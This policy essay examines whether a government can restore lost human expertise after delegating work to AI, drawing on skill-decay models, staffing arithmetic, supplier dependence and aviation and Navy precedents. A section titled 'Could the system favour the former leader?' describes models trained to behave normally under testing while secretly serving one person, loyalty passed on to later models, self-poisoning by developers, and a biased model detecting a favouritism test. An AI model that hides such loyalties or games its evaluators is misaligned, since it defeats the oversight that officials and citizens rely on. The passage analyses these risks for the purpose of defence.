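Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are inadequate. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to undo them, and whether something else can substitute for what was lost. By these standards, a fraud unit whose last investigator retired ten years ago has suffered a much larger loss than a registry that can rehire last year's clerks.

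The loss can also be irreversible for a government even if the country can eventually recover. Suppose a country needs twelve years to rebuild its prosecution service, but its government has only four years before it loses power to the party it was trying to prosecute. The service would not be rebuilt in time for that government to use it.

### A sudden collapse or a slow decline

Kulveit and colleagues fear a gradual but "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. Other writers expect a sudden collapse once AI passes some level of ability or use. The two mechanisms call for different responses.

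A collapse of this kind would involve a threshold, or tipping point. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, defines a *tipping point* in its glossary as a level of change beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly, and does not return even if the cause goes away. If skills behaved like this, an office could rely more on AI every year with little harm, then lose nearly all its ability after one more small increase, and switching the AI off would not bring that ability back.

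A gradual loss is more likely to build up than to be reversed. Each time an expert retires and nobody replaces her, the office has one fewer person who can do the work and teach it to others. A manager can reverse any of these small losses by hiring, but nothing forces her to. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes this process in software companies, where cuts to junior hiring lead to a shortage of experts years later. It compares the likely result to the trouble organisations already have with ageing computer systems that few people know how to maintain.

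If there is a threshold, a government should find out where it is and stay well below it. If the loss works like a ratchet, no level of neglect is entirely safe, but hiring again would help in almost any year. The falls in recruitment and slow erosion of practice seen so far look more like a ratchet, while the case for a threshold rests mainly on mathematical models.

### A model with two stable states

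The most detailed of these models is by Park and colleagues, who published it in March 2026. It has one equation for human skill and one for reliance on AI. The equation for skill is:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is delegation, the share of tasks given to AI. The left side is the rate at which capability changes.

The first term on the right is learning. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, so this term shrinks as D rises. It is also small when H is low, because people build on what they and their colleagues already know, and when H is close to 1, because little is left to learn. The constant *a* sets the speed of learning. The constant *e*, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, represents the ability to start again from nothing, for example with textbooks. The last term is forgetting, which happens at speed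 *b* and grows with delegation.

The second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = gD(1 − D)(K − H) + sD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert, and D̄ is the average delegation across the population. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by *g*. They also copy one another, with a strength set by *s*.

When K is below 1, the two equations have two stable states, one where people have full skill and delegate nothing, and another where they have no skill and delegate everything. A society drifts towards one or the other depending on which side of the boundary between them it starts. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable, so even slight delegation tends to grow until people depend on AI completely.

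In the equations, the tipping point is therefore an AI capability (K) of 1, not 0.85. The lower figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation in each person's skill and delegation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. Skill falls before K reaches 1 because chance pushes some people across the boundary and others then copy them. When Park and colleagues changed their assumptions, the steepest fall came at a K between about 0.825 and 0.925.

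This threshold seems to depend heavily on the simulated people's initial skill and delegation. They begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than roughly five in six of them. In another run of the equations, described in the paper's supplement, skill starts at 0.95 and delegation at 2 per cent, and skill stays near 1 for every K below 1. The simulation also assumes that AI can do 70 per cent of tasks, a figure that appears in neither equation.

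To place real systems on the scale, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by experts' scores on four tests covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 two years later. Today's models would presumably score 1, the scale's maximum. The equations predict full dependence at that score too, so it hardly matters now whether the threshold is 0.85 or 1.

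It matters much more whether test scores determine how much work people delegate. By late 2026 AI had been above the supposed threshold for more than three years, and most government offices still used it for only part of their work. This suggests that budgets, laws and old computer systems influence delegation at least as much as the AI's ability does, and the second equation includes none of them. It does not refute the model, because a collapse that takes decades would not be visible yet. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

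### What happens when the AI is switched off

Park and colleagues also claim that skill barely returns even without AI. A society that delegated a capability for a decade, they write, would need centuries of practice to recover it. Their own equation provides a way to test this. With the AI switched off, D is 0, the forgetting term disappears and only learning is left:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)

Solving this for the time it takes to go from no capability to half of full capability gives:

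time = [ln((0.5 + e) ÷ e) + ln 2] ÷ [a(1 + e)]

With *e* at 0.01, the time for half of the lost capability to return is about 4.6 ÷ *a*, where *a* is how fast people learn. Park and colleagues estimate *a* at 0.013 from school mathematics scores, which gives about 350. They don't state the unit, but the scores are dated by year, so this probably means 350 years. Their uncertainty range for *a*, from 0.008 to 0.038, gives times from about 570 down to about 120 years. If *a* were 0.5 a year, the time would be about 9 years.

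The paper gives inconsistent recovery times. With *a* set to 0.05, as in its simulations, the formula gives about 92 time units. The main text gives 77.8, which matches a start from 1 per cent of capability instead of zero. The supplement gives about 2,000, which assumes that learning stays at its initial speed until full capability, whereas in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns.

Another problem with the claim about a decade of delegation is that the school scores imply very slow forgetting (*b* = 0.004) as well as slow learning. At that rate, ten years of complete delegation would leave 96 per cent of the original capability, and losing half would take about 170 years. A loss within a decade followed by centuries of recovery is possible only if fast forgetting from one set of data is combined with slow learning from another.

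So in the model, the loss is not strictly irreversible if a government can keep the AI switched off, but keeping it off would be difficult. Suppose skill is close to zero, the AI is at 0.9 and people are free to use it again. With the simulation's values for *g* and *s*, both 0.5, delegation would climb from 5 to 95 per cent in about nine time units, while regaining half of the skill would take 92. A government would have to hold delegation down for many years while its staff worked more slowly and less well than the AI.

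Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach a similar conclusion using different equations, which describe an individual learner. If the share of tasks she delegates stays fixed, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started. Two outcomes are possible only if she adjusts her delegation according to how well she and the AI perform. With the default values, a learner who has half of full skill ends up with none if she delegates slightly more than a third of her tasks, and with full skill if she delegates slightly less. When the AI is better, more learners end up with no skill.

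Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted their model to data, and they present it as a guide to the kinds of outcome that are possible. They also tried a version in which people learn something by studying what the AI produces. That version still had a state of low skill and heavy delegation, but skill no longer fell to zero. An official who reads AI drafts attentively might similarly keep part of her skill.

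Park and colleagues' model also has a single outcome if the share of tasks delegated is fixed. At the rates of learning and forgetting used in their simulation, people who always delegated a fifth of their tasks would keep about 85 per cent of full capability, those who delegated half would keep about 41 per cent, and those who delegated nine tenths would keep almost none. The decline is steep, but a government could reverse it by changing the rule that sets how much is delegated.

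This is fairly encouraging for public offices. In the models, people are free to drift into delegating more, but in a public office the law and managers partly decide how much staff delegate. A justice minister can order prosecutors to draft every tenth indictment themselves. However, the minister faces much the same pressure as the individual learner, because cases will pile up if prosecutors work without the AI, and the public will notice the delays long before any gain in skill.

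### Skill estimates from school tests

The difference between 9 years and 350 comes entirely from the value of *a*. Park and colleagues estimated the value of 0.013 using mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They measured delegation by the share of each country's population that was online. Their estimate of how fast a society could relearn a lost skill is therefore based on school mathematics and internet use, mostly in years before anyone had a capable chatbot.

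Each round of PISA tests a new group of pupils, so a falling average means that later pupils learned less than earlier ones had by the same age. The data don't show adults forgetting a skill or anyone relearning one. No country in the data set gave up the internet and recovered, so the speed of recovery is an extrapolation from how scores moved while internet use was rising.

Other things also changed in those years. In the series Park and colleagues used, the OECD average has fallen 28 points since 2003, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic's school closures. They reply that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper in countries with more internet use. Both points are fair, though Park and colleagues accept that neither establishes a cause.

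Results published in September 2026 can be used to test the model on scores it was not fitted to. With its fitted values and about nine in ten people online, the model implies that the OECD's mathematics average would fall by 4 or 5 points between 2022 and 2025. The average actually fell by 9 points, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Science scores did not change, although the pupils had the same phones as those in the mathematics results. Türkiye was the only OECD country to improve significantly in mathematics, reading and science, according to Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam, Both in the United States* (2026). The model would have predicted a decline there, because most Turks are now online.

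One result does fit the model. According to the OECD (2026), mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries between 2015 and 2025 but by only 8 points among the other participants. Internet use has generally been lower outside the OECD, but the two groups also differ in many other ways, such as how many 15-year-olds attend school.

The estimates of forgetting are no more reliable. Park and colleagues took one figure each from studies of pupils, endoscopists, drivers using satellite navigation and airline pilots, and chose the forgetting rate *b* to match it. They report that the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but the pupils' rate is per lesson, the endoscopists' per week and the other two per month. Converted to a monthly rate, the endoscopists' figure is about 43 times the pilots'. The endoscopists' figure also depends on the disputed Polish colonoscopy study.

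Adults who train for a job seem to learn much faster than the school scores imply. Even if a newly certified American air traffic controller counts as only half competent, reaching that level in about three years implies an *a* of about 1.5, more than a hundred times the school estimate. But the controllers had the advantage of experienced colleagues to teach them, whereas capability near zero in the model means that hardly anyone is left to teach. The number of remaining teachers may therefore matter more than any general speed of learning, and a simple headcount makes its effect easier to see.

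### A service of 1,000 experts

A hypothetical service has 1,000 expert investigators. It introduces AI and stops hiring, and 6 per cent of the remaining experts leave each year. After ten years it has 539 experts, and after twenty it has 290.

A new government then starts training again. Each expert trains one junior for three years, and 60 per cent of the juniors qualify. Experts continue to leave at 6 per cent a year, so 83 per cent remain at the end of each three-year cycle. The newly qualified juniors bring the total to about 1.43 times the number of experts at the start of the cycle.

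| Experts left when training restarts | How the service could reach this number | Experts after one three-year cycle | Time to return to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 | 10 years without hiring | 771 | About 5 years |
| 290 | 20 years without hiring | 415 | About 10 years |
| 29 | 57 years without hiring, or dismissals | 41 | About 30 years |
| 0 | Everyone has left | 0 | Never, without outsiders |

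The example assumes one junior per expert because tacit knowledge passes between people who work together. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model in which a novice becomes exactly as skilled as her mentor. If that is right, the most skilled investigators are also the most valuable teachers. A service that loses them first could return to 1,000 people and still be worse than before.

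The recovery times are sensitive to the other assumptions. If only 44 per cent of juniors qualified, the historical rate for American controllers, recovery would take about 8 years from 539 experts and about 16 from 290. If each expert could train two juniors at once and 60 per cent qualified, recovery from 290 would take about 5 years. If each expert could train only one junior at a time and fewer than 17 per cent qualified, there would be too few new experts to replace those who left.

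In this example, the loss is slow to repair but reversible as long as any experts remain. A service with half as many experts needs about six more years to recover. If nobody is left to teach, the service would need outsiders. It might also relearn some of the work from written rules, as the Nordic accounting firm did, though tax accounting is probably easier to learn from a book than questioning a hostile witness.

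Retirement alone would take decades to remove nearly all of a service's experts. At 6 per cent a year, going from 1,000 experts to 29 takes 57 years. If 15 per cent left each year, it would take about 22. Real departures would be less steady, since a service that has hired nobody for forty years will have lost nearly everyone to old age. But a government that stops hiring for a decade will still have many experts, unless it also dismisses them or they lose their skills through lack of practice. These figures count everyone who stays as a full expert, which may overstate the remaining expertise after twenty years of AI doing most of the analysis.

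A government with a four-year term could finish only one cycle. If it started with 539 experts, it would leave office with about three quarters of the original number, which might be enough. If it started with 290, it would leave with about two fifths. Whether the loss is practically irreversible also depends on how many people restoration requires. An office like Albania's SPAK might need only 50 good investigators. A service with 290 could supply them immediately, while one with 29 would need almost five years to train enough.

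Training also takes experts away from cases. If teaching took a third of their time, 290 experts would do the work of about 193. A government in a hurry to prosecute former ministers would be tempted to put its best investigators on those trials and postpone the teaching. It might win the trials, but each year without training would shrink the service by about 6 per cent.

### Who would block rebuilding?

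The recovery times in the example assume that training starts at once and continues without interference. A finance ministry might object because, for the first three years, it would be paying for trainees who finish few cases as well as for an AI system that already handles the caseload. Governments do sometimes reverse such savings, as when the Dutch civil service increased hiring after earlier cuts. But ministries usually hire because work is piling up. If AI keeps up with the work, the only argument for new staff is that the country may need them later, which is much easier to reject when budgets are tight.

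The companies that supply the AI would also have reason to resist, because they would lose income if officials took work back. They may also hold much of what officials need to do that work. A supplier may be the only one that knows how its system links cases, or it may store the records in a form that staff cannot search without it. If the old government signed a ten-year contract in its last months, its successor might have to pay a large penalty to leave. A supplier could also help, for a fee, by training staff or handing over the records in good order, and a well-drafted contract would have required this.

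The former rulers' allies have the strongest motive to obstruct the training of new investigators, because those investigators might investigate them. They may still control a presidency, a court or enough seats in parliament to hold up a budget, and Poland's experience since 2023 shows how much a hostile president can delay. Even without blocking the training programme, a party that is likely to return to power could deter recruits by announcing that it will close the new unit. Talented young lawyers would then face three years of training with a fair chance of losing the job at the end, and some of the best candidates would go to law firms instead.

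Finally, the restoring government might slow its own repair work, as Albania did when it left places at its school for magistrates unfilled. In the example, if disputes over money and contracts delayed the first group of trainees by eighteen months, the trainees would qualify six months after a four-year term had ended.

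## Could a restoring government use AI instead of trained people?

If new investigators will qualify only after the next election, a government might question whether it needs them. Its predecessor let experts go because AI did their work well enough, and a change of government will not make AI worse at that work. The new ministers could change the system's instructions within days, without purging staff, facing their resistance or waiting for trainees. If this is right, the loss of trained officials is not an obstacle to restoring checks on power, because the state could still investigate and audit.

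AI might serve a restoring government better than human staff would. An AI system can keep every note that anyone entered, while experienced clerks take their memory of old cases with them when they retire. It could also help recruits learn faster, and could search far more of the former regime's files than any audit office could. NIK's auditors needed a year to examine Poland's Justice Fund and 22 of the organisations it paid, whereas an AI system could read every file on every grant the fund has made.

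Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders made a political version of this case in *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They criticised the Trump administration's use of AI but argued that a different administration could use the same technology for public ends, such as a first review of disability claims. They said this would require leaders to act in the public interest, agencies to disclose how they use AI, and independent inspectors to enforce the rules. A restoring government can meet the first two conditions by itself, but it may lack the independent inspectors needed for the third.

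### How quickly a government can change its AI

The United States ran something close to a test in 2026. President Donald Trump ordered the federal government to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, after it refused to drop its limits on military use, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order came on Friday 27 February, and by Monday the State Department, the Treasury and the health department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*.

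Three days is fast enough to support the objection. But civilian agencies may have had little to dismantle. FedScoop's examples of how they used Anthropic's models include analytical reports at the Commerce Department and document summaries at the border agency.

The Pentagon, which used Claude on its classified networks, took almost eight months to stop using it. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another takes minutes, but technicians have to disconnect each integration separately and the replacement has to pass security reviews. A specialist who had helped the military adopt chatbots told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying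 a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after its deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

Confusion about the rules may have added to the delay. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month they learned that they could ignore the order for now (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A federal judge struck down the blacklisting in late August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A restoring government that dropped its predecessor's supplier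 could also expect lawsuits.

Even so, eight months is far less than the nine years or more that the American aviation authority needed to replace its controllers, so the objection holds on speed. But the Pentagon still had people who knew the work and could return to Excel and judge whether the new model was any good. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American she worried that people might trust the new system too much early in the change. Users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and would check for its mistakes while the replacement made different ones. In an office without experts, perhaps nobody would notice the new mistakes.

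### Who controls the system when power changes

A new government must control an AI system before it can redirect it. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. But when a ministry rents a commercial model, the supplier keeps the weights. The ministry's administrators hold the passwords and keys needed to change the system's instructions or read its records. If administrators appointed by the old minister leave without handing these over, the new minister has to ask the supplier for access. The contract determines whether the supplier must help, and how quickly.

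The logs, which record what officials asked and what the system did, matter most for investigating the old government, but they may not exist. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data. The agency may then hold the only copy, and outgoing ministers could delete it. Poland's new government took office almost two months after the October 2023 election, which would have been ample time to delete such logs.

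So AI preserves institutional memory well when officials retire, but it offers little protection against a minister who wants to destroy that memory. If a minister shreds a file, the clerk who registered it can still remember it and testify later. An AI system also contains only what people entered, so if prosecutors were told by phone to drop a case, the reason will not be in the system.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

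Someone outside the country may also be able to cut off the government's access to AI. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

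Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The US government lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company planned to restore access the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

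The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so an office that lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could have used a somewhat weaker model on Monday. But the order showed that a government can cut off users in other countries within hours and without explaining why, even though it was not an attempt to interfere with any foreign court or ministry.

A restoring government might have particular reason to worry about relying on foreign AI. Poland has asked the United States to extradite its former justice minister. If Polish prosecutors could analyse the case only with an American model, their work would depend on the same government that is deciding whether to hand him over.

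A government can reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones. A model somewhat behind the best would probably be good enough to search grant files. But the government would still need technicians to run it and people to judge its findings.

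### Could the system favour the former leader?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes two ways an AI workforce could serve one person. A head of state could openly demand that government systems put his orders first. A successor could discover this fairly easily, because it would appear in the system's instructions or in its responses to ordinary requests. Or someone could train a model to behave normally in tests and favour one person when it mattered. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals in this way. If such a model helped to develop later ones, it could pass its loyalty on to them, so buying a newer version would not remove the problem.

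Davidson and his co-authors think leaders of AI companies are the most likely source of hidden loyalties, and they were writing about systems much more capable than those of April 2025. A justice minister with an ordinary software contract would find it hard to plant one in a model. Still, Fortune reported in March that a Pentagon official feared a developer could poison its own model.

A corrupt minister has easier ways to hide records than tampering with the model. He could have an administrator leave certain folders out of the search index, or set the system to ignore grants below a certain size. Replacing the model would not help, because the new one would search the same incomplete index. Only someone who knows which files should be there can discover the gap, and a clerk with twenty years in the registry might notice it at once.

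Officials could test for cruder favouritism by giving the system the same grant application twice, once under the name of the former minister's ally and once under a stranger's, and comparing the results. This would take little expertise, but a biased model could still pass if it detected the test.

### Rules that the last government learned to satisfy

A system with no hidden loyalty could still help a leader who wants to weaken checks. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models what happens when a government builds AI into its decisions and then loses power to someone with different aims. To make AI's decisions defensible in court, agencies need fixed criteria that decide which actions pass review and which need a closer look. A new leader can submit different versions of a plan until one passes. In simplified form, the chance that he finds at least one damaging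 version that works is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(attempts per decision point × number of decision points)

Here *p* is the chance that a single version passes, does real damage and stays in force long enough to matter. If *p* is one in a thousand and the leader makes 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points, he has a 63 per cent chance of success. A rule limiting him to five attempts at each point would reduce that to 22 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because Peterson has no data on how often such attempts work. In a traditional office, the leader would have to persuade many officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist.

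Trained staff also matter in the model, because an agency can send only as many doubtful cases to human review as its reviewers can handle. If AI processes 80 per cent of an agency's decisions and staff can review 20 per cent of the total, one AI-processed case in four can go to a person. If half the reviewers leave, only one in eight can. The agency then has to settle more cases by fixed criteria, which are easier for a leader to learn.

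This creates two problems for restoration. First, the former government's approved actions will all have passed review, so a new government that asks the AI to look for breaches of the same criteria may find very few. The rejected versions would reveal more. If a ministry rewrote a grant competition eleven times until it passed, an investigator would want to read all eleven drafts, provided the logs survived. Second, Peterson expects later democratic governments to repair only part of what they inherit, because dismantling a large system costs more than each further repair seems worth.

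The model mainly concerns the danger from an autocratic successor. If AI lets a restoring government redirect the state in days, the next government can do the same. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. A restoring government that runs its prosecution service with obedient software could bring cases quickly, but its successor would inherit a service in which nobody could refuse an order.

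### Who could judge the AI's findings?

AI is most useful to a restoring government for searching files, but the benefit depends on how many investigators are left. Suppose the former government left 100,000 grant files, of which 1,000 are corrupt. An AI system flags 95 per cent of the corrupt files and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones. Investigators would have 2,930 files to check, about a third of them corrupt. A team of 50, spending two days on each file, would finish in about six months. Without AI, the same team would need about 18 years to read all 100,000 files. A service with only two investigators would need about 13 years to check the flagged files.

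Better AI would raise fewer false alarms and could do much of the second check itself. The government would still need to know how often the AI was wrong. Missed cases are hard to measure, because only about 50 of the unflagged files in this example would be corrupt, and a random sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none of them. Testing the system on files that human auditors had already examined would be better, as long as such audits exist and are not too old.

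Some of the AI's findings can be checked without an expert. If it reports that an evaluator dated a scoring sheet after the competition closed, a trainee can open the sheet and look. Deciding whether a ministry designed a competition for a chosen winner takes much more knowledge. A second model from another company could check the first one's reasoning, but Peterson points to evidence that tricks that work on one model sometimes work on others, so two models that agree may both be wrong for the same reason.

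Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. This is an advantage over an official who can say she forgot. But someone has to decide what the auditing system should look for and what to do when it raises an alarm.

Courts have sometimes accepted computer evidence that nobody could properly explain, and convicted innocent people because of it. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. English law presumed that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had little means of finding any. The High Court concluded in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and in 2024 Parliament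 quashed most of the convictions. A Dutch court was stricter in 2020, when it stopped the use of a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how it worked.

Prosecutors can avoid much of this difficulty by using AI only to find evidence. If software finds a bank transfer, the court can still examine the transfer itself. But a prosecutor has to explain what the transfer proves, and the defence may ask whether the search missed documents that would help the accused. A restoring government should be prepared to answer such questions well, because former ministers will call their trials political.

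*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a more optimistic case for AI in oversight. Caputo argues that nobody can meaningfully review government action they cannot understand, and that AI could make it much easier for judges and legislators to examine a large record. One American air quality rule that changed a single number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Caputo wants agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing and versions, which would help a new government work out which version made which decision. Caputo also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. But Caputo writes about American administrative decisions rather than criminal trials, and the audits would still need competent auditors.

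### Proposals that would help the objection succeed

Three proposals would make it safer for a restoring government to rely on AI, though all three work best if in place before anyone captures the state.

Law-following AI would refuse instructions that break the law, whoever gives them. Forethought supports the idea but lists open questions, including which laws a system should follow and how it should decide that an action probably breaks one. Such a system should have refused to change evaluators' marks to help a favoured applicant to the Justice Fund. But it might well have approved many of the minister's discretionary grants, because parliament had widened the fund's purposes in 2017 and the constitutional court later upheld the provisions it ruled on. Law-following AI could also obstruct restoration. Polish lawyers still disagree about which judges hold office validly, so a system would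 need to be told whose rulings to obey.

A government that uses several AI suppliers can more easily leave any one of them. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon's AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But all three come from American companies, so a European government with the same arrangement would still be exposed to an American export order. Each extra supplier also adds another system to certify and another set of mistakes for staff to learn to spot.

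Legislatures and courts could have their own AI tools and access to the records of how ministries use theirs. Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively, treat those logs as federal records and give the GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security. If an audit office and a parliamentary committee each held a copy of the logs, an outgoing minister could not destroy every copy alone. This is probably the most useful of the three proposals for restoration, because a new government can replace a model or a contract but cannot recreate deleted records. A leader who controlled both institutions could still destroy the logs, and Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards.

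### When AI replaces lost staff and when it deepens dependence

AI could replace most of the lost staff in work whose results are easy to check, such as registering claims, linking cases and searching files. The government would need surviving logs and a system it controls or can quickly replace. For corruption cases, it would also need a few dozen people who can test the AI's findings and defend them in court. An office like Albania's SPAK is about the right size, and with AI it could probably handle far more cases.

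AI would deepen the dependence if the new government inherited a system from a single supplier and had nobody who could tell when the system was wrong. Ministers might not know they had a problem, since the system would keep producing findings. They would then be relying on the supplier's word, or on the work of administrators the former government chose.

The same AI could lead to either result, depending on whether the government keeps training people. In the hypothetical service with 290 remaining experts, 226 would be left after a four-year term if the government let AI do the work and trained nobody. With ordinary three-year training, there would be about 390. If AI tutors that give hints instead of answers cut the training to two years, two groups could qualify within the term, and the service would end it with almost 640. Nobody has shown that AI can shorten an investigator's training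 by a third, and the calculation assumes that as many trainees would still qualify.

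## What would keep enough human capacity in place, and at what cost?

A government that keeps training investigators while AI handles most of their cases is paying for skills it may never need. Proposals for limiting the loss range from regular tests to a reserve of former officials, and they differ a lot in what they would preserve. Some practical evidence comes from airlines, which have tried to maintain a manual skill, and from the US Navy, which has revived one it had given up.

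### Testing staff without the system

To calculate Social Europe's dependency index, an office would regularly test its staff with and without AI and track the gap between their scores. If its auditors found 90 of 100 planted irregularities with AI and 60 without it, the gap would be 30. A better AI system that raised the first figure to 98 would widen the gap to 38, even though nobody had lost any skill. The unassisted score is therefore more useful to track.

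No public office seems to have published such an index. *The generative paradox* (2026) treats expertise as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse and departures, but acknowledges that this is not yet a validated measure.

The US Navy has come closest to testing staff in this way. Collisions in 2017 killed 17 sailors, and early the next year the Navy tested 164 officers who had recently qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command assessed each one. They had some concerns about 66 per cent and found significant problems with another 18 per cent, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019). Personnel records would not have revealed these problems, because all the officers were formally qualified.

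The Navy used the same test to judge a new course. Some of its students, who had never served at sea, did better than qualified officers with more than a year's experience, though only 18 students took part. According to a later update to GAO's *Navy Readiness*, the Navy ran a second round of tests in 2020, then replaced them with ten checks spread over an officer's career. The Navy also compares test results with logbooks showing how much practice more than 1,400 officers have had. An audit office could do the same by testing its staff on old cases whose answers it already knows.

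### A fixed share of work by hand

Tests can reveal a loss of skill but do little to prevent it. Park and colleagues suggest requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI, or one day in five. In their simulation, with AI at 0.9 of expert ability, this rule left average skill at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without it. That is 92 per cent more, as they report, but people still lost more than 60 per cent of the skill they started with. The paper sets its threshold for resilience at 0.5, and only the strictest rule they tried, 40 per cent of tasks without AI, passed it, at 0.528.

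The skill equation implies that someone who always did a fifth of her tasks by hand and gave AI the rest would end up with less than 1 per cent of full skill, at the simulation's rates of learning and forgetting. People in the simulation keep more skill, probably because AI can do only 70 per cent of their tasks. None of these figures comes from observing officials, so there is no good reason to prefer 20 per cent to 10 or 40. A ministry could find a better figure by giving similar teams different quotas of work to do by hand and testing their skill.

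A quota also treats all tasks alike. Yao would have people keep practising only the parts of an old routine that required judgement, and drop the parts that were only a burden. An auditor gains little from adding up columns by hand, but much more from deciding which documents to compare.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists alternatives to a quota. An employer can require a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access to AI, or have her commit to a judgement before she sees the AI's answer. The oil company Shell makes early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI. Committing to a judgement first is probably the safest of these for citizens, because the AI can still catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

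### Manual flying

Park and colleagues cite American guidance on manual flying as a precedent for their quota, but in that guidance, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA tells airlines to avoid rules such as ten hours a month "unless based on scientific evidence". Airlines should instead encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. The captain decides each time, considering weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

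The FAA issued its first alert about manual flying in January 2013, after an analysis of flight data found that manual handling errors had increased. That July, an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the speed fall too far. In November the FAA required training in several manual manoeuvres, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

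The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand more often after the 2013 alert. Two of the nine airlines inspectors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Asking pilots would not have settled the question. In a 2010 study of 30 airline pilots, 80 per cent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's average scores on manual manoeuvres fell below the FAA's standard.

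Practice varied in Europe as well. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, found that some airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. *Manual Flight Operations*, a 2024 advisory from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, cites a survey in which a significant number of pilots reported that their manual skills had declined. The evidence shows only that regulators recognised the problem, though aviation is often said to have solved it.

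### Navigating by the stars

Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars with a sextant. Satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. The US Naval Academy cut its required course in 1998, and the Navy ended all celestial navigation training in the fleet in 2006 (Military Times, *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, 2015). The Navy later brought the training back because it feared cyber attacks on electronic navigation. Training for ship navigators resumed in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015 on instructions from the Navy's most senior officer (Arneson, *Charting a New Course*, 2015).

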